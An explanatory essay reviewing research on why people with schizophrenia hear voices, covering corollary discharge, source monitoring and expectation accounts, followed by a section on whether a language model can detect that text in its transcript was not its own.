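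Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, used the more precise task, in which people silently say "ba" or "bi" at the moment a recorded voice says one of the two. They tested 142 people in Sydney and Hong Kong, of whom 55 had schizophrenia or a related disorder and currently heard voices, 44 had such a disorder but did not currently hear voices, and 43 were healthy controls. Everyone did matching, mismatching and listening trials, as in the earlier experiments.

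The researchers expected matching syllables to reduce the N1 in the healthy controls and in the patients without current voices, but not in the patients who heard voices.

The controls showed the expected pattern, but in the patients who heard voices, matching syllables made the N1 larger. The patients without current voices showed a third pattern.

| Comparison of N1 size | Healthy controls | Patients with current voices | Patients without current voices |
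|---|---|---|---|
| Matching compared with listening | 0.7 µV smaller (d = 0.38) | 1.4 µV larger (d = 0.41) | No significant difference (d = 0.09) |
| Matching compared with mismatching | 0.5 µV smaller (d = 0.33) | 0.9 µV larger (d = 0.34) | 1.5 µV larger (d = 0.45) |
| Mismatching compared with listening | No significant difference (d = 0.08) | No significant difference (d = 0.18) | 1.3 µV smaller (d = 0.43) |

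The voltages are the midpoints of the confidence intervals, and d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The three groups' patterns differed by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.001), with no significant evidence that this depended on the city. But the effects were as modest as in the earlier experiments, so about a third of the patients who heard voices probably had a *smaller* N1 for matching syllables than for listening. Whitford and colleagues hope the measure will become a biological marker for schizophrenia or for hearing voices, but at present it could not reliably identify individual patients.

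A missing prediction does not explain the larger response. In the subtraction described earlier, if the corollary discharge for a silent "ba" never arrives, the error should stay at 10, the same as for just listening. To raise it to 12, the prediction would have to be −2, so that subtracting it *added* to the response. A similar reversal happened in the fly with its head upside down, but there is no direct evidence of one in patients.

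Whitford and colleagues propose instead that inner speech makes matching sounds stand out more for people who hear voices. Since the N1 is larger for loud sounds, its size may reflect how much a sound stands out. They suggest that when a sound stands out more, it could be hard to tell whether it is internal or external.

This explanation does not show how a silent thought comes to sound like a voice. The N1 in the experiment was a response to a real recording, and a patient who finds that recording unusually prominent is not mistaken about where it came from.

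### Patients without current voices

If the abnormality explains voices, patients who don't hear voices should respond more like healthy people than patients who do. But on one measure, the patients without voices responded less like healthy people. Both patient groups responded more to matching than to mismatching syllables, the opposite of the healthy pattern, and the average difference was larger in the patients without voices. The two patient groups differed more clearly when the researchers compared silent speech with listening, but differences in attention could more easily affect that comparison.

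Whitford and colleagues think both groups have an abnormally boosted response to sounds that match their inner speech. They think the boost reflects a general susceptibility to schizophrenia, and that people tend to hear voices when it is strong enough to raise the response above its level when they are only listening. Patients who don't currently hear voices would then fall between healthy people and patients who do.

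The symptom ratings provide some support for this. Across all 99 patients, those with worse voices tended to have a larger N1 for matching syllables relative to listening, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.22, p = 0.027). The severity of voices was not significantly related to the gap between matching and mismatching syllables.

The severity of patients' voices was much more strongly related to something the researchers had not predicted. Patients with worse voices had a larger N1 for *mismatching* syllables relative to listening (−0.40), and this also held among the patients who currently heard voices (−0.42). If voices arise because the brain mishandles the words someone is silently saying, it is odd that severity is most closely linked to the response to different words. Whitford and colleagues speculate that a weaker response to badly predicted sounds might somehow protect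 against voices.

They also offer an explanation for the reduced response to mismatching syllables in patients without voices. When people just listen, they have no prediction at all, whereas someone who silently says "bi" has a partly correct prediction of "ba", so the error is smaller. But a fully correct prediction should then have reduced the response even more, and in these patients the response to matching syllables was not reduced at all.

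None of the 44 patients in this group had heard voices in the previous week, but 28 had a history of hearing them, 15 had none on record, and the information was missing for one. Those with a history did not differ detectably from those without, but with only 15 people in the smaller group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Whitford and colleagues say that repeating the experiment with patients who had never heard voices would be highly informative but difficult to arrange.

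The groups differed in other ways too. Patients with current voices took more antipsychotic medication, an average equivalent to 18 mg of olanzapine a day, against 13 mg for the others. They also had more severe delusions, and more of them had been diagnosed with schizophrenia rather than a related disorder. Neither medication dose nor delusions correlated significantly with the differences in the N1. This makes a simple effect of dose less likely, but the researchers did not assign the doses, so they can't rule it out.

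Patients may also not have done the task properly, since nobody can check whether someone has said "ba" in her head. Whitford and colleagues reply that if patients had ignored the instruction, every trial would in effect have been a listening trial, and the three conditions would have produced the same response. This is a good argument against the possibility that patients did nothing, but it doesn't rule out that they did something slightly different, such as saying the syllable late or noticing the matches more.

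### Preparing to speak

*Impaired motor-to-sensory transformation mediates auditory hallucinations* (2024) comes closer to the comparison that Whitford and colleagues wanted. The researchers, based in Shanghai, tested 20 patients with schizophrenia who heard voices and 20 who had never heard them. They checked that patients in the second group had never heard voices by interviewing them, reading their medical records and asking relatives or carers. The two groups took similar doses of medication.

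The researchers thought the standard theory left a puzzle: a brain that fails to suppress a sound may make it seem stronger or less familiar, but that doesn't explain why someone would hear a voice when there is no sound. They therefore proposed two signals. One, which they call a corollary discharge, suppresses hearing in general as soon as a person intends to speak. The other, which they call an efference copy, makes the auditory cortex *more* sensitive to the particular syllable she is about to say. Both terms usually have broader meanings.

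To separate the two, the researchers varied what people knew before speaking. On some trials, participants saw a pair of meaningless symbols, which meant they should get ready to speak but didn't show them what to say. On others, they saw the syllable in advance, such as "ba" or "ga". A recorded syllable played while they were preparing, and the researchers compared the N1 response to it with the N1 response when people only listened.

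In an earlier experiment with healthy people, general preparation had reduced the response, and preparing a particular syllable had increased the response to that syllable. The patients' results were different:

| | Getting ready to speak, syllable unknown | Preparing a known syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Smaller response | Larger response to the prepared syllable |
| Patients who had never heard voices | No significant change | Larger response to the prepared syllable |
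| Patients who heard voices | No significant change | Larger response to *other* syllables |

The researchers interpret the results to mean that the general suppressing signal fails in both groups of patients, while the syllable-specific signal fails only in those who hear voices. Among the patients who hear voices, those with more severe voices also showed a greater increase for the wrong syllables (r = 0.56).

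The evidence that general suppression fails in *both* groups is weaker than it looks in the table. When the researchers compared each group with the healthy participants, only the patients who heard voices differed significantly. The healthy participants also came from the earlier study, and the groups differed in age and education.

A simple computer model reproduced the results using "motor" units that dampened all the "auditory" units through one pathway and boosted the matching auditory unit through another. To fit the patients who heard voices, the researchers reduced the dampening to about a sixth of its healthy strength and moved most of the boost to the wrong syllables.

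They describe this misdirected boost as a "noisy" signal, but that word doesn't quite fit. If the boost for "ba" had only become blurred, "ba" should still have received at least as much of it as the other syllables, but in the fitted model the others received about eight times as much. The model shows that a fault of this kind could produce the EEG results, but it doesn't explain why the boost would favour the wrong syllables.

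The Shanghai experiment and the silent-syllable experiment also suggest different faults in people who hear voices. Whitford and colleagues found an enlarged response when the sound matched the patient's silent syllable, whereas the Shanghai researchers found one when it didn't match the syllable the patient was preparing to say aloud. The tasks are different enough that both results could be right, since the Shanghai patients heard the sound before they began to speak. But the theory did not predict the difference in results. Both experiments still support the broad idea that speech affects hearing abnormally in these patients.

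### Whether the voices are inner speech

None of these experiments shows that a hallucinated voice is inner speech. In the silent-syllable task, patients deliberately say "ba" silently when a line reaches the middle of a screen. The voices they hallucinate may have a different origin.

Questionnaires provide some evidence that inner speech and hallucinations are connected. For *The moderating effect of cognitive impairment on the relationship between inner speech and hallucinations*, Mahfoud, Hallit and colleagues (2023) interviewed 189 patients with long-term schizophrenia in a Lebanese hospital. Hallucinations were more severe in patients whose inner speech was more like a conversation (r = 0.57) and in those who experienced other people's voices in it (r = 0.52). Condensed inner speech, which resembles notes, had almost no relationship with hallucinations (r = 0.02).

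This would be expected if some voices develop from inner speech that already sounds like dialogue. But a patient who hears her neighbour's voice might well report the same experience twice, as a hallucination and as "other people" in her inner speech. The correlation could then arise even if the voices had nothing to do with inner speech. Many of the patients also had serious cognitive difficulties, which may have made it hard for them to report fine distinctions between inner experiences.

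Another difficulty is that hallucinated voices often sound like someone else. If the man in the kitchen were failing to recognise his own inner speech, one might expect him to hear his own voice. *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia* makes this objection and suggests that the hallucination more plausibly begins as the imagined voice of another person. The man might imagine a woman criticising him and then fail to recognise that he had imagined her.

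This solves the problem of whose voice he hears, but it may weaken the case for a faulty corollary discharge. If the man silently imitates the woman, his motor system may send a prediction, which may fail. But if he recalls her voice from memory, the other route that Ma and Tian describe, there may be no motor command and so no corollary discharge to go wrong.

The answer may differ between kinds of voice. Whitford and colleagues suspect that their effect is strongest in people who hear their own thoughts aloud, since this experience is the most obvious candidate for misperceived inner speech. They had too few patients to compare this group with people whose voices give commands or comment on what they do.

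### What a causal test would need

Whitford and colleagues call their results "perhaps the strongest evidence to date" that problems with inner speech help cause hallucinated voices. The results show a more specific association than earlier studies had found. But the researchers measured the patients' brain responses only once, when the patients already had the disorder, so the experiment can't show that the abnormal response came before the voices. Nor can it show that the response affects anyone's sense of authorship, because the researchers never asked the patients who had produced a syllable.

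The causation could run the other way. Someone who has heard voices for years, some of which repeat or answer her thoughts, might become very alert to any voice that says what she is thinking. That alertness would then make her response larger when a recorded "ba" matches her silent "ba". It would have to act within about a tenth of a second of the sound, which is fast but possible, since attention can affect the N1.

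Whitford and colleagues suggest following people over time. Researchers could test people at high risk of psychosis before any of them hear voices, then see whether those with the abnormal response are more likely to hear voices later. If they are, the voices can't have caused the abnormal response. A third factor, such as an early stage of the illness, could still have caused both.

A stronger test would change the response deliberately. Tan and colleagues propose using brain stimulation to restore patients' normal auditory responses, then checking whether patients become better at recognising their own words and have fewer hallucinations. Such a study should show that the stimulation changed the prediction and didn't just make patients calmer or more attentive. In the silent-syllable task, for instance, real stimulation, but not a sham treatment, should change the response to matching syllables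 more than to mismatching ones.

Researchers could also try to disrupt the prediction in healthy people. *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia* warns that making volunteers hear their own inner speech as if someone were playing it back would reproduce only an unusual kind of hallucination. The result would be more convincing if volunteers imagined another person speaking and heard that person when their monitoring was disrupted. Researchers would first need to know much more precisely which part of the brain to disrupt.

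## Can a failed prediction explain why a voice seems to belong to someone else?

If the man in the kitchen fails to predict his own silent sentence about the toast, the sentence might surprise him. But surprise alone doesn't explain why he hears a woman criticising him. Most objections to the comparator account concern this gap, though some philosophers doubt that thoughts come with predictions at all.

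Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, uses the term "puzzle of extraneity" for the question of how someone's own thoughts can seem to be another person's. He thinks an answer has to identify what changes in the experience, given that people do much of their ordinary thinking without feeling effort. It also has to explain why patients attribute the thought to someone else instead of just not claiming it as their own.

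### Whether thoughts have commands to copy

A woman who reaches for a cup has a goal before her arm moves, so her brain can copy the command to her arm and use it to predict the result. Thinking doesn't obviously work this way. Before she thinks "I should ring the dentist", she would have to intend to think it, and that intention is already more or less the thought. If the intention must also be marked as hers, she must first intend to form it, and so on without end. The philosophers Kathleen Akins and Daniel Dennett raised this regress in 1986.

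The philosopher John Campbell proposed in 1999 that the brain compares each thought with an intention to think it, and that this keeps a train of thought coherent. Gallagher objected that if the thoughts are already conscious, the thinker can notice for herself when they wander. Langland-Hassan adds that checking whether a thought is on topic is different from checking who produced it. For example, a woman whose mind drifts from the dentist to lunch doesn't suspect that someone else produced the thought about lunch.

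The best reply to the regress is to give up intentions to think and keep commands to speak. Inner speech consists of words, and the speech system may prepare silent words much as it prepares audible ones. People make the same sort of slips when they recite "unique New York" silently as when they say it aloud. A command to the tongue to form a word is not another thought, so it needs no earlier thought to explain it.

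This reply limits what the account can explain. The account covers thoughts in words, but some patients seem to report inserted pictures. And if the command only specifies how to say a sentence, a successful prediction shows that the sentence came out as prepared, but not that the person meant it.

### Comparing the prediction with the intention

If the inner voice is itself the prediction, the comparator account needs something else to compare it with. Lauren Swiney and Paulo Sousa propose one in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*.

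Standard models of movement contain more than one comparison. The brain compares the predicted result of a movement with the actual sensation, as in the traditional account of voices, but it also compares the predicted result with the goal, before the movement happens. Swiney and Sousa use the comparison with the goal. On their account, inner speech works like this:

1. A person intends to say something, and her speech system prepares the command.
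2. A copy of the command goes to the forward model, which predicts how the words would sound and how they would feel in the mouth.
3. Her brain suppresses the command itself, so her mouth doesn't move. The prediction becomes conscious, and this is the inner voice.
4. Her brain compares the prediction with what she intended to say. A match contributes to her feeling of being in control.

On this account, the prediction is the inner voice, so a faulty forward model would change how the voice sounds. The man might intend a quiet mutter about the toast and hear something loud, slow and sharp. Because this wouldn't match his intention, it would also seem outside his control.

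This improves on the traditional account, which predicts only that a voice will *feel* as if the patient did not produce it and doesn't explain why patients report that voices sound different from their own thoughts. Patients in one study described differences in speed, volume and clarity, and most said that their ordinary inner speech was "more like words in the head than a voice in the head".

But Swiney and Sousa don't specify the fault, so their account is compatible with almost any strange voice. They also concede that if inner speech is a prediction of sound, their account doesn't explain why so many people experience ordinary inner speech as silent. The account also fits thought insertion poorly, because a mismatch with an intention should make a thought seem out of control, whereas patients say that somebody else produced it.

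### Tunes and other uninvited thoughts

A song stuck in the head, like an intrusive thought, comes unbidden but doesn't seem to belong to someone else. People may be unable to stop it, but they don't conclude that another person is putting it in their minds.

People can also control a voice without a sense of authorship over it. *Voluntary control of auditory hallucinations* discusses people who have some control over their voices but still experience them as voices.

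A defender of the traditional comparator account can distinguish a missing signal from a mismatch. Simon Jones and Charles Fernyhough, whose version Swiney and Sousa criticise, propose that a person who makes no prediction lacks an "emotion of self-authorship". The failed comparison then produces an "emotion of other-authorship". Perhaps a tune stuck in someone's head comes without the first emotion but doesn't trigger the second. Langland-Hassan objects that nobody seems to notice an emotion of self-authorship in ordinary thinking, and he doubts that an unnoticed feeling can be part of experience.

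His own proposal is that the difference lies in the pattern of the experience, and he introduces it with a demonstration. If you close one eye and press gently on the side of the other through the lid, the scene wobbles. If you move the eye normally, the image on the retina also shifts, but the room looks still because a signal based on the motor command removes the effects of the shift. There is no such signal when a finger moves the eye.

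Most theorists think the brain does this by predicting the new image and comparing it with the one that arrives. Langland-Hassan points out that the brain could instead delete what it doesn't need. A film editor who knows that every red frame is followed by three useless ones can cut them automatically, without making copies of the useless frames to compare with the originals. On this "filter" model, the brain would not need to predict a thought to mark it.

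He suggests that a similar filter normally keeps inner speech quick, abbreviated and easy to ignore when something happens in the outside world. If the filter fails, the words might arrive slowly and fully pronounced, and compete for attention as an outside sound would, though they would still lack the richness of a real voice. A patient might describe this halfway experience either as a voice or as an inserted thought, which would explain why the two reports are so hard to separate. A stuck tune lacks only the feeling of effort and has a normal sensory pattern, so it doesn't seem alien.

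Swiney and Sousa object that there is good evidence for predictive forward models across the senses, and that Langland-Hassan accepts prediction for touch and movement but rejects it for sight and hearing. Langland-Hassan also has to assume that his proposed filter for inner speech fails only occasionally, since patients have plenty of ordinary thoughts. He compares these failures to a runny nose, which doctors could blame on histamine before they knew why histamine levels rise and fall. That is a fair defence of an incomplete explanation, but researchers had measured histamine, and he offers no direct evidence that anyone filters inner speech.

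### From a surprise to a speaker

Even if one of these accounts explains why a sentence feels strange, we still need to explain why the man attributes it to a particular woman who calls him "you".

Raymond Cho and Wayne Wu make the objection most sharply in *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia*. The brain computes prediction errors for many purposes, such as correcting the path of a moving hand, and the size of an error measures only how inaccurate the prediction was. Some further process would have to interpret the error as "me" or "someone else", and that process would provide much of the explanation.

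Stephens and Graham offer one such process, an inference that runs roughly as follows:

1. This thought is intelligent, so somebody must have produced it.
2. It doesn't fit what I believe and want, so I didn't produce it.
3. Therefore somebody else did.

The inference also accounts for stuck tunes, which only repeat something and so give no sign of an intelligence at work. But many voices fit their hearers' wishes. Langland-Hassan cites a survey in which 48 of 100 patients with schizophrenia said they sometimes heard pleasant voices, and the case of a young woman who heard her dead father and grandmother give her useful advice about buying a car.

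He also finds the inference self-defeating. Before she becomes ill, a patient probably doesn't believe that people can put thoughts into each other's minds. When she first thinks "Someone is putting thoughts into my mind", that thought fits her other beliefs very badly. By Stephens and Graham's reasoning she should disown it as well, but she accepts it as her own conclusion.

Swiney and Sousa can explain some of what the inference leaves out, since an error in the predicted pitch or tone could make an inner voice sound like a stranger's. But random errors should produce a different voice each time, and many patients hear the same few people for years. An error in pitch also cannot change "I've burnt it" to "You've burnt it". For that to happen, the man would have to be composing the woman's lines himself, perhaps as one side of an inner conversation.

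In one study, 12 of 29 patients answered their voices in inner speech. Cho and Wu object that if the voice is also inner speech, the patient's monitoring has to fail for the voice's lines and work for his replies, switching back and forth during the conversation. They also ask why a general fault in monitoring would not more often make people hear music, noises or their own voices played back.

They prefer a simpler explanation, in which auditory and memory areas that store the sound of familiar voices become active by themselves. If the man's memory of his neighbour's voice becomes active, he hears his neighbour. He needs no separate signal that the voice isn't his own, because it is hers from the start. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' temporal lobes during surgery and showed that something like this can happen. One patient reported what sounded like "a bunch of women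 talking together".

Penfield's results show that activity in these areas is *enough* to produce a voice. Nobody has shown that a failure of monitoring is enough. But his results don't show that voices in schizophrenia begin this way, and Cho and Wu admit that spontaneous activity alone doesn't explain why the voice so often belongs to one person and says unpleasant things.

If they are right, however, the man is correct to deny that he spoke the woman's sentence to himself, but wrong to think that anybody spoke it.

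### Working out where words came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye studied a similar problem in memory. Someone who remembers locking the front door may have locked it or only imagined doing so. Johnson and Raye proposed that memories are not labelled with their origin, so people infer it from features of the memory, a process called source monitoring. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, such as the cold key and the rain, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental effort.

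Richard Bentall applied the idea to hallucinations in 1990. According to the review article *Hallucinations*, he described telling internal from external events as a skill that fails in people who hallucinate. On this account, the man would form his sentence normally, then misjudge where it came from.

Source monitoring can fail even when the judgement itself works normally. An unusually vivid inner sentence resembles something heard, and a sentence that comes without effort lacks one of the usual signs of thinking. A person may also judge too loosely and accept a faint impression as a real sound. The theory can explain how people recognise a stuck tune as imagined, even when it is both vivid and effortless. A man who hears an orchestra while he is alone in the shower can use the context to work out that he is imagining it.

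Stephan-Otto, Núñez and colleagues (2023), in *Neurocognitive bases of self-monitoring of inner speech in hallucination prone individuals*, looked for such errors in 37 healthy people. Participants studied 96 words, half common, such as "book", and half rare, such as "apron". They read some aloud and heard the experimenter read the others. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw 48 of these words mixed with 48 new ones and had to say which were old. The researchers reasoned that common words come to mind easily in inner speech, so people who confuse inner speech with perception should mistake new common words for old ones.

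To separate good memory from a readiness to answer "old", they calculated a response bias:

bias = false recognitions ÷ (1 − (correct recognitions − false recognitions))

Suppose Ana recognises 70% of the old words and wrongly accepts 20% of the new ones. The difference is 50 percentage points, so her bias is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Ben recognises 80% and wrongly accepts 30%. He distinguishes old from new words as well as Ana does, but his bias is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

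People who reported more experiences like hearing voices had a stronger bias for common words (standardised coefficient 0.38, p < 0.05). The coefficient for rare words was slightly larger (0.41), but it was not significant in an analysis that included more variables. The researchers treat this lack of significance as a sign that familiar inner speech causes the errors, but the behavioural results give little reason to think that the relationship is specific to common words.

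In the scans, however, people more prone to hearing voices had more activity in language areas and the anterior cingulate when they falsely recognised rare words. The anterior cingulate helps people decide when the evidence conflicts. The relationship did not appear for common words. Stephan-Otto and colleagues suggest that common words seemed so familiar that participants accepted them without checking.

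Few participants had much experience of voices, however. The average score was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 9, and nobody scored above 4. Participants also judged whether a word was old, not who had said it. The study supports a link between proneness to voices and a loose standard for accepting words as familiar, but it does not show that people prone to voices mistake their own sentences for someone else's.

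The psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman also thought that people infer the origin of a voice, but he thought the original fault was in speech production. In 1986 he proposed that disturbed planning produces inner speech that conflicts with what the person is trying to think or say. She notices that she didn't intend the words and infers that they came from elsewhere. *Hallucinations* reports that by 1994 he and his colleagues were attributing the disruption to "parasitic" memories that interfere with language production.

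On the comparator account, the man means to say the sentence, but his brain fails to register that he meant to. On Hoffman's account, he never meant to say it, and his sense that he didn't is accurate. Hoffman's account makes it easier to understand why the words might be as unwelcome as "Kill God". But people have unintended thoughts all the time, so Hoffman also needs to explain how hearing a voice differs from having a tune stuck in your head.

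### Hearing what one expects

Someone waiting for an important call may hear the phone ring while she is in the shower, because the sound of the water is ambiguous and she expects a ring. An influential theory holds that hallucinations arise in the same way, when the brain gives too much weight to what it expects and too little to what it senses. Researchers call these expectations "priors", a term from Bayesian statistics for what one believes before seeing new evidence.

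A simplified formula shows how the weighting works:

belief that there is a sound = (weight × expectation + evidence) ÷ (weight + 1)

Suppose the woman would put the chance that the phone is ringing at 80% based on her expectation alone, and at 20% based on the evidence from her ears alone. If her expectation has a weight of 1, it counts as much as the evidence, and she puts the chance at 50%. If it has a weight of 3, she puts the chance at (3 × 80% + 20%) ÷ 4 = 65%, although the sound is the same.

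In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested the theory by teaching people to expect a tone. They first measured how faint a tone each participant could detect in noise. They then paired the tone with a checkerboard pattern over 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, the tone was usually just loud enough to detect. As the experiment went on, more trials had a fainter tone or none. On each trial, participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident.

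The choice of participants was unusually good. Researchers who compare patients who hear voices with healthy people can't tell whether a difference comes from the voices or the illness. Powers and colleagues tested four groups:

| | Diagnosed psychotic illness | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hears voices | 15 people | 15 people |
| Does not hear voices | 14 people | 15 people |

PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That’s Teaching Scientists About Perception* reports that researchers approached an association of psychics in Connecticut to find people who heard voices every day without being ill.

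Every group sometimes reported a tone when the checkerboard appeared in silence. People who heard voices did so more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis (p = 0.00006), and were more confident in these reports. Voice-hearing accounted for about a quarter of the variation that diagnosis left unexplained, which is a large effect. The groups responded similarly when the tone was loud enough to detect easily, so the voice-hearers were not simply pressing "yes" at random.

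Powers and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers, with a weight like the one in the formula above. Voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations (p = 0.0004). Diagnosis was instead associated with being slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was breaking down.

People might have reported a tone without hearing one, because they thought it likely. Brain scans offer some evidence against this. Auditory areas that responded to real tones were more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. But listening hard for a tone may also increase activity there. And the decision stage of the model seems to vary only in how noisy it is, so a mere readiness to say "yes" may appear in the model's estimates as a strong expectation.

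The finding has held up better than many in this field. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* describes consistent results from these conditioning tasks across several samples, and *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports a stronger effect in people at high risk of psychosis. Researchers disagree about which expectations matter. In some experiments, people prone to hallucinations seem to generally expect to hear speech in noise, but are no more sensitive than others to expectations the experimenter supplies.

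The theory offers an explanation of why a voice seems to belong to a particular person. Someone who has come to expect criticism from one woman expects her voice, her opinions and the word "you" together. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it used tones, which have no speaker. Participants were wrong about whether there was a sound, and were not asked whether they had produced it themselves.

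### Predictions that are too weak and too strong

On the comparator account, people hear voices because a prediction is missing or faulty, whereas on the expectation account the prediction is too strong. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* finds evidence for both accounts, although they seem at first to contradict each other.

The two predictions may concern different things. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* suggests that the brain uses one kind of model to cancel the effects of a person's own actions, and another to compare possible causes of what the person senses. The first could be too weak while the second is too strong. The man's brain might fail to cancel his muttered sentence, leaving an unexplained impression of speech, and then attribute it to the woman he expects to hear. This would explain why the voice seems to belong to a particular person, which the comparator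 account alone does not. But few experiments have measured both kinds of prediction in the same people, so this is still only a way to reconcile the results.

Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen combine the accounts more loosely. In their model, as Swiney and Sousa describe it, a person's sense of agency depends on several cues, including signals from the motor system, the content of the thought and the situation, which the brain weighs against each other. A failed prediction might then make an insult seem to come from someone else, but not a dull sentence such as "The bins go out on Tuesday".

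They also stress that the feeling of agency can conflict with the judgement of agency. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer. Similarly, a patient may reason that, because the room is empty, she must have produced the voice, yet still feel that it is someone else's.

*Reconciling competing mechanisms posited to underlie auditory verbal hallucinations* (Thakkar, Mathalon and Ford, 2021) focuses on imagination, which can be voluntary or involuntary. It proposes that the crucial question is whether someone has a sense of agency for the *act of imagining*. A novelist may imagine a woman's voice in great detail and know all along that she is imagining it. The man in the kitchen may be imagining his critic without that sense of agency. If so, the critic's "you" needs no further explanation, because it is part of what he imagines.

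Wilkinson (2014), in *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination*, uses the general prediction framework differently, to allow for at least three types of voice with different causes. This is plausible given how much voices vary.

Accounts that combine several causes are probably closer to the truth than accounts with only one, but they are harder to refute. If researchers can decide after an experiment how much each cue counted, a model with several cues can fit almost any result. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) complain that theorists often describe their accounts too vaguely to test, and use different tasks to test rival accounts. They want experiments in which the rival accounts predict different results.

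### Before the words or after them

For the sense of authorship, the most useful experiment of this kind would concern timing. On the comparator account, the brain has a signal about its own speech before the words arrive, or at the latest as they do. On the source-monitoring account it needs no such signal, because a person can judge the words afterwards by their vividness, effort, content and context. The accounts then predict different results when researchers change one of these and hold the other constant:

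| What researchers change | If authorship depends on a prior signal | If authorship depends on a later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, while the words sound and mean the same | People disown more of their own words | Little or no change |
| The vividness or content of the words, while the prediction stays intact | Little or no change | People disown words that are vivid or out of character |

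Some results favour a later judgement over a failed prediction as the explanation. Patients in Johns and colleagues' experiment made more errors about their own voices when the words were insults, and those in Allen and colleagues' experiment made errors when they were only listening to recordings. Healthy people can also be misled after they speak. When an experiment secretly swapped the words speakers heard themselves say, they often accepted the replacement as their own.

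*The Brain's Voices*, a brain-imaging study of people who hear voices without a psychiatric diagnosis, suggests the opposite. When they deliberately imagined a voice, the supplementary motor area became active before the auditory areas did. When they hallucinated one, both became active at the same time. An early motor signal therefore seems to accompany voices that people know they are imagining, but not voices they hallucinate. But Cho and Wu would also expect this result if the auditory areas had become active by themselves, because there would have been no command to speak and so no signal that could have been lost.

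A combined account allows for both kinds of evidence, with the early signal as one cue among several. But only the early signal could help in some cases. Suppose two sentences have the same sound, meaning and context, but a person produced only one of them. She couldn't tell which was hers from the features of the words, but she could still know if her brain had registered the command to speak.

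## What could tell a language model that text is its own?

A standard language model has no counterpart to the brain's record of a command to speak. A sampler outside the model chooses each token, and only that token is passed back to the model. If a researcher types the same token into the transcript, the model receives the same input and does the same calculations.

Models can still detect some inserted text, because it usually differs from what they would have written. But they have to infer where the text came from using the text itself, which limits what any model could detect.

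### The same tokens, the same activations

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. A token's activations depend on that token and the ones before it, and the model predicts the next token from the latest token's activations.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that these calculations normally involve no chance. The same tokens, weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and arithmetic give the same activations. Chance enters afterwards, when the sampler draws a token.

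Suppose a recipe so far reads "Add a pinch of", and the model gives "salt" a probability of 84%, "sugar" 14% and "pepper" 2%. The sampler in effect divides a line from 0 to 1 into three stretches, with "salt" running from 0 to 0.84, "sugar" from 0.84 to 0.98, and "pepper" from 0.98 to 1. It then draws a random number, 0.91, which falls in the stretch for "sugar". The software adds "sugar" to the text but never passes the 0.91 to the model.

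It follows that the model has no record of the sampling:

1. The model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens in front of it.
2. Sampling a token leaves the weights alone and adds nothing to the transcript except the token.
3. So if a researcher types "sugar" where the sampler would have put it, all the activations are the same.
4. The model computes its next words from those activations, so it is exactly as likely to say "I wrote that" in either case.

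The activations do preserve the words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for practically any weights that ordinary training produces, two different texts produce different activations at the last token. They also found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons across six models. So in principle the activations identify the whole text so far, but not who put it there.

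The argument requires the tokens to be the same, not just the visible text. There is often more than one way to split a word into tokens, so a typed passage may contain a split that the model would rarely produce. That split would be a clue that the model didn't write the passage, but the clue would still be in the tokens.

The arithmetic may also differ slightly. Software usually processes inserted text all at once and generated text one token at a time, so it may add the same numbers in a different order. The order can change the result because models often use 16-bit numbers, which can't represent 2,049 exactly. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the 1s together first gives 2,050. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared two ways of running the same model, one that reused stored calculations and one that repeated them for every token. In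 16-bit arithmetic, the two always ended up producing different text. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numerical difference almost vanished and the text was the same.

Such rounding differences would be a poor way to tell whether a model wrote a text, because they depend on how the software ran. When a conversation resumes, the software may also process the model's own earlier replies all at once. Chodavarapu and Xu did not test whether a model could detect these differences.

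*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how someone outside the model can check its output if they have kept the seed that generated the sampler's random numbers. They run the model over the finished text and repeat each draw. If the draw after "pinch of" was 0.91, which would not have selected "pepper", but the transcript contains "pepper", something is wrong. The model can't do this check itself because it doesn't have the seed.

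### Surprise and entropy

A model predicts the next token at every position, whoever wrote the text. After "Add a pinch of", it predicts "salt" even if a researcher then inserts "pepper". The activations behind that prediction remain available when the model processes the inserted token, so it could use them to compute how well the token matches the prediction.

The surprise of a token measures how improbable the model found it:

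S = −ln(probability of the token)

The entropy measures how uncertain the model was before the token arrived. It is the average surprise over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

H = sum of (probability × surprise)

With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat. The recipe works out as follows:

| Next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
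| salt | 0.84 | 0.174 | 0.146 |
| sugar | 0.14 | 1.966 | 0.275 |
| pepper | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.078 |
| Entropy | | | 0.50 |

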